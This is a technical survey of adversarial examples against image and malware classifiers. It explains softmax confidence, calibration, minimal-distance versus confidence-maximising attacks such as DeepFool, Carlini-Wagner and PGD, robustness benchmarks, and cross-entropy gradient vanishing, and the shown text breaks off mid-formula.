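# High-confidence and low-confidence adversarial examples: attack objectives, detection and the reliability of confidence scores

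## Adversarial examples and what a confidence score measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to spam filters. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a simple filter and leave it readable. About ten years later, researchers found the same weakness in the deep neural networks that recognise objects in photographs, and images have been the usual test case since.

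Most classifiers output a confidence score with each answer, and it is natural to read this score as the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a classifier gets two altered images wrong, one at 51% confidence and the other at 99.9%. Whether the second error is worse, as it appears to be, depends on what the score measures and what "worse" means.

### From raw scores to a percentage

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier predicts the class with the largest of these numbers, and that number is the confidence score.

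Given a photo of a cat, a toy classifier with three classes might compute logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 11.11. The results are 66.5% for cat, 24.5% for dog and 9.0% for fox. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change these percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

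The margin, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, is the difference that matters most to an attacker. For the cat photo it is 1 − 2 = −1. A negative margin means the classifier is right, so an attack has to raise it above zero. The inputs where the margin is zero form the decision boundary between the true class and its nearest rival. When only two classes have an appreciable score, an error with margin m has confidence 1/(1 + e^−m), so the 51% error has a margin of 0.04 and the 99.9% error has a margin of 6.9. When more classes have appreciable scores, the margin alone doesn't determine the confidence. For example, a wrong class can win a near three-way tie with 34% confidence. The number of pixels an attacker must change to raise the margin by one unit depends on how steeply the logits vary around the particular photo, so the margin doesn't measure the distance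 between images.

Researchers often call an adversarial example "strong" if the model gives the wrong class high confidence and "weak" if it does not. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) objected to this usage in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*. They altered a photo of an apple until ResNet-50, a standard image network, labelled it a radio, by driving up the logits of two classes at once. The top two logits rose from about 39 and 38 to 190 and 189, and then to 523 and 522, while confidence in "radio" fell from 0.75 to 0.71 to 0.57. Judged by confidence, the last image is the weakest of the three, but its top logits are about ten times the highest logit that any genuine photo in the ImageNet validation set produced, which was about 52. A wrong answer with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 can therefore come from an image that only just crossed the decision boundary or from one with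 extreme logits. Confidence is also uninformative at the top of the scale, because softmax rounds to 1 and hides any further growth in the logit.

### How much the attacker may change

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It began as a photo that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues shifted the pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with a much higher confidence of 99.3%.

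That figure of 0.007 is a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, usually written ε. The two most common measures of change are L∞ and L2 distance. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many values change. L2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use both, along with a count of altered pixels (L0), and acknowledge that no such measure perfectly matches human perception.

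*VanillaBench* (2026) describes the settings of RobustBench, a public benchmark for classifiers under attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, RobustBench lists 98 models at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 models at an L2 budget of 0.5. The two budgets allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 pixel values, and an attacker who changes all of them by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Under the L2 budget, an attacker could instead shift a single value by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids. RobustBench scores a model by its accuracy under a standard set of four attacks, so an error made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99.9% confidence.

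Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small change can move a logit so far because its effects add up across many inputs. In a linear model, a logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size w, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum will raise the logit by ε·w·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01 (a figure made up for illustration), the logit rises by about 10.5. That would raise a margin of −3 to about 7.5, above the 6.9 that corresponds to 99.9% confidence. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for this to work.

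How confident the error turns out to be also depends on the model. The same paper reports one attack, at one budget (L∞ of 0.25), on several classifiers of handwritten digits:

| Model | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (a deep network) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network trained on adversarial examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |
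| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An RBF network responds only near stored points, and its scores fade with distance. Its average confidence was 60.6% on clean digits and 1.2% under attack, a drop large enough to serve as a warning. The top score of a ten-class softmax cannot fall below 10%, so this network evidently scores each class separately. But RBF networks generalise poorly. The same researchers also tried deeper variants, and those that resisted attack did badly even on their training data. The network trained on adversarial examples made far fewer errors, but it was still confident when it was wrong.

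### What the attacker knows and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute every logit, and therefore the margin, and can work out which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than query the system. Some systems return confidence scores, which the attacker can use to estimate which changes help. Others return only the predicted label, but even then recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained weights.

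An attacker can also craft an adversarial example without working on the target directly. The attacker trains a surrogate, a separate model that does the same job, attacks it with full access, and tries the result on the real system. Carlini and Wagner cite this method to justify assuming full access throughout their own work. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. For example, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it learned from pictures of animals. However, the attacker can measure the margin only on the surrogate and has to guess how much confidence the real system will assign to the same image.

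Attackers also differ in the error they want. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class and usually produces the nearest one. (Biggio and Roli call these attacks "error-specific" and "error-generic", and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.) Some target classes are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest and the hardest. The harm an error causes also varies, and it need not rise with confidence. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit at 51% confidence could matter far more than getting a dog's breed wrong at 99.9%.

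### Calibration

A confidence score works as a probability only if it matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition, which is that a model is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes at confidence p are correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct.

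The standard summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model classifies 100 test images, and its predictions are split into two bins at a confidence of 0.5. The lower bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.40, of which 20 are right, so accuracy is 0.50 and the gap is 0.10. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 48 are right, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but ECE ignores the direction and adds the two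 weighted gaps.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident. They plausibly attributed this to the training loss, which falls as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by making its probabilities more extreme. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. They also found a remedy that takes little computation, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. This changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

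*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of image models were both accurate and well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that still newer models tend to be underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, had an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the older and less accurate Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016, but it could worsen calibration on heavily corrupted images, and it left another recent model, EVA, worse calibrated than before. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models that express their confidence in words reported near-100% confidence in objects that were not in the picture.

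### Why softmax is not the probability of being right

Even a perfectly calibrated model could make the 99.9% error, because calibration describes an average over a population of inputs, normally an unmodified test set. On that population, the model is wrong on average once in every thousand predictions made with 99.9% confidence, and an attacker tries to produce inputs that cause such errors. If someone submits a thousand successful adversarial examples, each classified with 99.9% confidence, the model's accuracy on them is zero, whatever its ECE on the test set.

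A more basic problem is that softmax cannot express "none of the above", because it divides a total of 1 among the available classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes a ReLU network's softmax output for one class approach 1, under a mild condition on the weights. ReLU networks use a very common type of unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Past some point, the scaled input stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow without limit. Neither temperature scaling nor rejecting low-confidence inputs can prevent this.

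Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) objects more strongly, arguing that simple low-dimensional pictures of the problem are misleading because a deep network on a complex task filters its inputs for the features it learned to detect. On this account, confidence reflects how strongly those features are present and how familiar their combination is.

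That defence seems fair for odd inputs that nobody designed, but it is much weaker for adversarial ones, because an attacker can manufacture the familiar features. Biggio and Roli describe attacks on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. With a large enough perturbation, the network's internal features for the altered images became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the images still looked nothing like that class. A high score on such an image accurately reflects the features the network computed, even though the object is misidentified.

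### Three senses of "dangerous"

One adversarial example might be more dangerous than another because it is more likely to succeed. An image misclassified with 51% confidence and one misclassified with 99.9% confidence have both already succeeded on the model the attacker used. Their success can differ only when conditions change, for example when the image is given to a different model or photographed first. The 99.9% image might then still succeed where the 51% image fails, because it has a larger margin.

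Confidence could also make an adversarial example easier or harder to catch, depending on the check. A rule that rejects anything below 90% confidence stops the 51% image and lets the 99.9% one through. But Ozbulak and colleagues suggest checking the raw logits as a first line of defence, and that check could flag their radio image, which had a logit of 523 but a confidence of only 57%.

A high-confidence error might do more harm than a low-confidence one, depending on how the system uses the score. A program that only prints its top label treats an error at 51% confidence the same as one at 99.9%. Guo and colleagues describe systems that do use the score, such as a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure, or a diagnostic tool that passes doubtful cases to a doctor. In these systems the 51% error may do little damage, because it triggers the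 fallback, while the system acts on the 99.9% error without that check.

NIST describes a commercial phishing webpage detector that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made most of these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. The samples excluded pages that the detector had confidently classified as harmless, so the count doesn't show how many adversarial examples were among those pages.

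## The two attack objectives: smallest change or greatest wrong confidence

Whether a model misclassifies an adversarial example with 51% confidence or 99.9% depends largely on which optimisation problem the attacker solved. Some attackers look for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. Others first set a limit on the size of the change, then make the model as wrong as they can within that limit.

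In symbols, let x be the original image, δ the change, ‖δ‖ the size of the change, and m(x + δ) the margin of the altered image, which is positive when the model is wrong. A minimal-distance attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) > 0

and a confidence-maximising attack solves

maximise m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Both also keep every pixel within its valid range. Each problem involves the size of the perturbation and the confidence in the wrong answer, but one optimizes the quantity that the other limits. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, treat them as one problem with two competing aims, because more confidence in the wrong answer requires a larger perturbation.

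They call the two families MinNorm and FixedBudget. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses the terms "zero-confidence" and "fix-perturbation". "Zero-confidence" refers to the margin, which is zero on the decision boundary, although the confidence there is still about 50%. Many fixed-budget attacks maximise a loss function (such as the cross-entropy that training minimises) instead of the margin. These loss-maximising attacks also keep going after the first error.

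### Separate origins in malware detection and image recognition

The two objectives come from two groups working on different problems at about the same time. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied software that scans PDF files for malicious code. Such a scanner computes a score g(x) and flags the file if the score is zero or higher. An attacker only needs a score slightly below zero, but the defender can catch such a file by lowering the threshold a little. Biggio and his colleagues therefore argued that the attacker should push the score as low as the permitted changes allow.

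Biggio and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort, so the permitted changes don't depend on what a person would notice. Removing content from a malicious PDF isn't feasible, so the attacker mostly adds content, and features such as keyword counts can only go up. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), which looks back at attacks on PDF scanners, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get past a linear detector.

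Nonlinear detectors had looked much safer. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear detector, and they credited the nonlinearity. Biggio's group suspected that the attack was poorly suited to that kind of model. They used an attack based on the gradient of the score, the direction in which it changes fastest, and nonlinear detectors failed too. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that PDF detectors of the kind they had trusted were vulnerable.

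In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They wanted to understand what image networks had learned and had no attacker in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected changes to the background or to the object's shape. Instead, the changes were almost invisible, and the network labelled a range of quite different altered photos "ostrich".

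Szegedy and colleagues also compared these changes with random noise. An average change of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of two small networks that classify handwritten digits to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors. The smallest harmful change is the natural measure of how sensitive a network is.

### Stopping at the boundary

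The condition "the model gets it wrong" is awkward to optimise because the predicted class jumps from one label to another. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a smooth penalty, minimising c times the size of the change plus the loss for the target class. They repeated this for different values of c to search for the nearest image that the network labelled as that class. The method is slow because each value of c requires a new optimisation.

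DeepFool, from 2016, is much quicker. It treats the network as if it were linear around the current image. The attacker computes each logit and its gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with each pixel. If the logits were linear, the boundary with each rival class would be flat, and its L2 distance from the image would be the true class's logit lead over that rival divided by the length of that lead's gradient. The attacker moves the image to the nearest of these boundaries. Because the network isn't linear, the image usually misses the real boundary slightly, so the attacker repeats the process until the label changes.

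Suppose the true class's score leads by 2 and the gradient of that lead has length 5. The first step then has length 2/5 = 0.4. If the true class still leads by 0.3 at the new point, and the gradient there has length 3, the second step has length 0.1. The search stops as soon as a step moves the image across the decision boundary, so the model misclassifies the image with low confidence.

Nothing in DeepFool pulls the image back towards the original if the early steps went in a poor direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second kind of move. After each DeepFool-like step to the boundary, their method slides the image along the boundary towards the original. They prove that, under certain conditions, the two moves together converge to the nearest boundary point in the neighbourhood.

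DeepFool can make a much larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own slower attack, described below. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average L2 change was 0.85 and theirs was 0.17; on ImageNet, the averages were 0.91 and 0.32. The distance any such attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and sometimes a loose one.

### Going on past the boundary

The algorithm that Biggio and colleagues used for malware has no step that checks whether the attack has already succeeded:

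1. Compute the gradient of the score g at the current point, and scale it to length 1.
2. Take a step of fixed size against the gradient, which lowers the score.
3. If the point is now farther from the original than the budget allows, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until a step lowers the score by less than some small tolerance.

For example, a linear score might start at 2, with a gradient of length 5, a step size of 0.25 and a budget of 1. Each step lowers the score by 1.25, to 0.75, −0.5, −1.75 and then −3. The file gets past the detector at the second step, but the attack continues for two more. A fifth step would leave the permitted region, so step 3 of the algorithm cancels it and the attack ends at −3. A defender who lowers the threshold from 0 to −1 would catch a file that stopped at −0.5 but miss the one that reached −3.

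Biggio and colleagues also saw a danger in following the score alone. Gradient descent can reach regions without training examples, where the score is unreliable, especially if the attacker is working on a surrogate. They proposed an optional second term that favors similarity to known harmless files. With this term, the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score, but the real detector is more likely to give the same result as the surrogate.

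For images, the best-known fixed-budget method is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It moves every pixel by ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. On a two-class linear model, if the limits on pixel values are ignored, no other change within the same L∞ budget moves the score further toward the wrong class.

A deep network's gradient changes as the input changes, so a single step based on the starting gradient can be far off. Carlini and Wagner tested the single-step method by trying to make a network classify ImageNet photos as a randomly chosen class. Even when they searched for the best ε, it succeeded only 2% of the time. An iterative version by Kurakin and colleagues, which takes many smaller steps and clips the total change to ε, succeeded 99% of the time.

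Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made a standard test for image networks in 2017, works much like the malware attack. It repeatedly steps along the gradient and then returns to the permitted region. Biggio and Roli say that deep-learning researchers rediscovered this approach independently.

### What confidence costs

A linear classifier with two classes shows the trade-off exactly. Suppose its weight vector has length 5 and the true class leads by 2 logits on some image, so the margin is −2. If the attacker moves the image an L2 distance d straight towards the boundary, the margin m becomes 5d − 2, and the confidence in the wrong class is 1/(1 + e^−m).

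| Attack | Distance | Margin | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-distance | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Confidence-maximising, budget 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Confidence-maximising, budget 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.9997 |

The first row is the boundary itself, so in practice the attacker goes slightly further to change the label. An attacker who wants 99.9% confidence needs a margin of 6.9 and therefore a distance of 1.78, about four and a half times the distance to the boundary.

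Real networks are more complex than this example, but they can behave similarly. For the first 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. The logit of the target class rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. This result does not show what happens beyond the adversarial image, where the logit might climb faster or level off.

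An attack that maximises the margin exactly flips every input that any attack could flip within the same budget. If some image within the budget has a positive margin, the image with the highest margin must also have a positive one, so the model gets it wrong. Exact maximisation therefore gains confidence without lowering the success rate, though it usually changes the image more than is needed to flip it. With a budget of 0.3 in the example above, the highest possible margin is −0.5, so no attack of either kind can succeed.

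This depends on the attacker maximising the margin, because some other loss might be highest at a point where the true class still has the highest score. It also depends on finding the true maximum, which nobody can guarantee on a deep network. A fixed-budget attack may therefore fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the search missed one.

### κ, a dial between the two

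Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting that moves it from one objective towards the other. For a target class t, the L2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

and Z stands for the logits. The inner difference is the amount by which the target class trails its strongest competitor, and it turns negative once the target is in front. As the target's lead grows, f falls, until the lead reaches κ. After that f stays at −κ however large the lead becomes, so there is nothing left to gain except a smaller change. κ is therefore the margin that the attack demands before it counts a misclassification as done. (If there are more than two classes, the target must lead all of them by κ, so its lead over the true class is at least that much.)

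Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks, which makes them minimal-distance attacks. They raise it when they want examples more likely to fool a second model. In the linear example, the nearest image with a margin of κ is (2 + κ)/5 away. Setting κ to 3 produces the same image that the confidence-maximising attack found with a budget of 1, at a distance of 1 and with a confidence of 0.953. Setting κ to 8 reproduces the result for a budget of 2.

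This match would also hold for nonlinear models if both searches were exact, because the smallest change that reaches margin κ fits within a budget ε exactly when the highest margin within that budget is at least κ. With more than one image, it matters which number the attacker fixes beforehand. If κ is fixed, the size of the change varies between images, and if ε is fixed, the confidence varies. Suppose a second image has a true-class score of 7 on the same linear classifier. With κ at 3, the attack reaches the same confidence on both images, but the first needs a distance of 1 and the second a distance of 2. With the budget at 1, the first image reaches a margin of 3 and the second only −2, so the attack on the second fails.

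If the constant c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never leaves its original class. If c is too large, the optimiser takes whichever route to the target class is easiest at first and changes the image more than necessary. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values produced larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works. When comparing loss functions, they used 20 rounds of search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w. This procedure typically makes the attack 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, though it still takes no more than a few minutes per image.

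### Measuring sensitivity or measuring security

Biggio and Roli regard it as a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that minimal changes are good for studying how sensitive a model is, which was the aim of Szegedy and colleagues. For assessing a system's security, they consider it more reasonable to assume that an attacker would use all the changes available to maximise confidence in the wrong answer.

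A tester who runs a maximum-confidence attack at several perturbation budgets can plot the model's accuracy against the size of the change. Biggio and Roli call this plot a security evaluation curve. It supports statements of the form "if the change is no larger than ε, accuracy falls by no more than this much". They say that minimally perturbed examples support only a statement about an average level of perturbation.

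Some evidence supports their view. They cite Carlini and Wagner, whose high-confidence attacks broke several defences proposed against minimally perturbed examples. They also found, in tests on the iCub robot's vision system, that a defence that rejected images unlike the training data helped only against small perturbations.

The point about averages is the weakest part of the argument, because a minimal-distance attack yields the whole curve in one run. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the curve as

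accuracy at budget ε = share of images whose minimal distance is greater than ε

where an image that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero. Suppose the linear classifier from before gets four images right, with true-class scores of 2, 4, 7 and 12:

| True-class score | Minimal distance | Highest wrong-class confidence, budget 1 | Highest wrong-class confidence, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
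| 2 | 0.4 | 0.953 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.998 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.119 (attack fails) | 0.953 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 0.001 (attack fails) | 0.119 (attack fails) |

The four distances determine the accuracy at any budget, which is 75% at a budget of 0.5, 50% at 1, 25% at 2 and zero at 3. The confidence-maximising attack gives the same accuracies, but the tester has to run it again for every budget. The complaint about averages is fair only if the tester reports just a mean or median distance, which Cinà and colleagues describe as the usual practice for minimal-distance attacks. Biggio and Roli seem to have changed their minds on this point, since both co-wrote *Adversarial Frontiers*, which bases its whole evaluation on minimal distances.

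In a linear model, the last two columns could be calculated from the distances. In a deep network, knowing that an image crosses the boundary at 0.4 isn't enough to work out how confident the error could become at 1. This matters if the system acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence. At a budget of 1, the attacker can make the model wrong on two of the four images. The accuracy curve counts both errors, but only the first reaches the 90% threshold.

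A tester could count the confident errors by running the minimal-distance attack again with κ at 2.2, the margin that corresponds to 90% confidence. The four distances become 0.84, 1.24, 1.84 and 2.84, and only the first fits within a budget of 1. So the reply is sound if the tester wants to know how often the model can be wrong. Biggio and Roli's advice still holds where the score matters, as it did for the malware scanner with an adjustable threshold. A standard minimal-distance attack, with κ at 0, does not measure how confident the model's errors can be.

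Both curves come from attacks that may have missed some adversarial examples, so the model's true accuracy under attack could be lower than either curve shows. Neither method therefore gives the firm assurance that Biggio and Roli's wording suggests. Scionis and colleagues note that using more computation in the search can only lower their own curves.

### How recent benchmarks treat the two families

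AttackBench, a benchmark Cinà and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares both families of attack by distance. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image models and allows each attack at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. If an attack needs a fixed distance budget, the benchmark searches for the smallest budget at which it succeeds, so that every attack has a distance for every image. The optimality score compares these distances with the shortest that any of the attacks found, and 100% means that the attack matched the best result throughout.

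Attacks designed for a fixed budget do very well on this test. APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, tied for first with the minimal-distance attack DDN on CIFAR-10 under L2 distance, at 92.9%. Under L∞ distance, two versions of APGD took the top two places, with 97.6% and 97.5%.

The choice of software library made a bigger difference than the choice of family. Under L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The ART version restarted the attack five times at each budget by default, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets.

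*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of this work, warns against judging attacks by their success rate at a single budget, since an attack may do well at one value of ε and poorly at others. RobustBench still uses one budget for each distance, although AutoAttack, the set of four attacks it runs, includes one minimal-distance attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary.

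Scionis and colleagues examined how much the choice of perturbation budget affects robustness rankings. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places. All ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places as the L∞ budget varied. Some of these changes happen because one model is more accurate under small perturbations and another is more accurate under large ones.

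Their alternative is a set of minimal-distance attacks, chosen to get as close as possible to the best known distances for a given amount of computation. One of these is APGD with a perturbation budget that shrinks after each success and grows after each failure, which turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimal-distance one.

At RobustBench's own budgets, the results depend on the distance measure. Scionis and colleagues tested their largest set on 13 models that they had not used to build it. Under L2, it did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 and lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more. Under L∞, it did at least as well on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. A method built for one budget evidently keeps a slight advantage at that budget, at least under L∞, the distance researchers have studied most.

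AttackBench ranks attacks by distance, and Scionis and colleagues rank models the same way, so their scores, like RobustBench's, don't measure a model's confidence in its errors.

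## How the choice of loss affects how confident the error is

A fixed-budget attack changes an image until some loss function is as high as the attacker can get it. For most image attacks that function is the cross-entropy, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write as

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

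Here y is the true class, z_y is its logit and p_y is the probability that softmax gives it. Maximising the cross-entropy lowers p_y, but the loss doesn't depend on how the lost probability is divided among the other classes. The attack may therefore produce a low-confidence error or no error at all.

### High loss without high confidence

The table gives four possible classifier outputs for altered images, the first two from a three-class model and the last two from a ten-class model.

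| Output | Cross-entropy | Margin | Highest wrong-class probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class 0.0001, two wrong classes near 0.50 | 9.21 | 8.52 | 0.50 | Wrong |
| True class 0.01, one wrong class 0.99 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 0.99 | Wrong |
| True class 0.19, nine wrong classes 0.09 each | 1.66 | −0.75 | 0.09 | Right |
| True class 0.45, one wrong class 0.50, the rest share 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.50 | Wrong |

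An attacker may be able to push a three-class model to either of two outputs. The first splits the probability evenly between two wrong classes, so the model makes an error at 50% confidence. The second gives one wrong class 99%, but leaves the true class much more probability than the first does. An attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first, because this loss depends only on the true class's probability. Maximising the logit margin leads to the same choice, because the margin also grows as that probability falls towards zero. A larger margin guarantees a more confident error only when there are two classes.

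An attacker who wants a high-confidence error can maximise the largest wrong-class probability directly, as the MaxConfidence attack does against systems that reject low-confidence predictions. The attacker can also run a targeted attack on each wrong class and keep the most confident result. Each targeted attack raises its target class's probability by lowering the cross-entropy measured against that class.

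Of the ten-class outputs, the third has about twice the loss of the fourth, but only the fourth is an error. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would move towards the third and could miss the error. The margin ranks the two correctly because it is positive only for errors.

With K classes, a loss between ln 2 and ln K can come from either a correct or an incorrect prediction. A correct prediction can have a loss of almost ln K, because the true class can rank first with barely more than 1/K of the probability. An error can have a loss barely above ln 2, because the true class can have just under half the probability and still rank second. This range widens with the number of classes. It is empty for two classes, runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten, and runs from 0.69 to 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

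A careful implementation reduces this problem by checking the model's prediction after every step and keeping any image that the model gets wrong, whatever its loss, as described in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019). This check keeps misclassified images that the attack happens to reach, but it doesn't guide the attack towards them.

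### Why the gradient vanishes when the model is sure

Cross-entropy can also leave an attack with no direction to move in. Croce and Hein's formula for its gradient can take this form:

∇CE = Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇(zᵢ − z_y)

Each term in the cross-entropy gradient points in the direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's, and is weighted by that wrong class's current probability. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. If one wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability and its logit is 5 below the true class's, the total weight is about 0.007. If its logit is 20 below, the total weight is about two billionths.

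In exact arithmetic, the gradient's size would hardly matter to an L∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each entry. However, computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual 32-bit format, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the lead passes about 17, which removes the part of the gradient that pushes the true class down. At a lead of around 90 or 100, the wrong classes' probabilities become too small to store and round to zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero and so is its sign.

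Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had designed to resist attack. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on 1,000 images, using cross-entropy loss and an L∞ budget of 0.031. Almost every entry in the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. They then divided the network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing the loss. This does not change the network's predictions, but it gave the attack a usable gradient and produced a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

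Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues used to correct overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. A defender could instead multiply them by a large constant. The classifier would make the same mistakes as before, but a cross-entropy attack would find fewer of them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen unintentionally.

The gradient formula also implies that an untargeted attack has a weak gradient while the model gives the right answer high probability, and a strong one once the model gives a wrong answer high probability, because 1 − p_y is then close to 1. In a targeted attack, the weights add up to one minus the target's probability, so the gradient is strong at first and fades as that probability rises. The attack therefore tends to stall when the target's softmax probability is about 1.

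### Losses that don't saturate

The simplest remedy is to leave out softmax and use the margin, which Croce and Hein call the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner:

CW = −z_y + max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

Its gradient is that of the leading rival's logit minus that of the true class's logit, at full weight, however sure the model is. The scale of the logits still affects it, though, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause masking here too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

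DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

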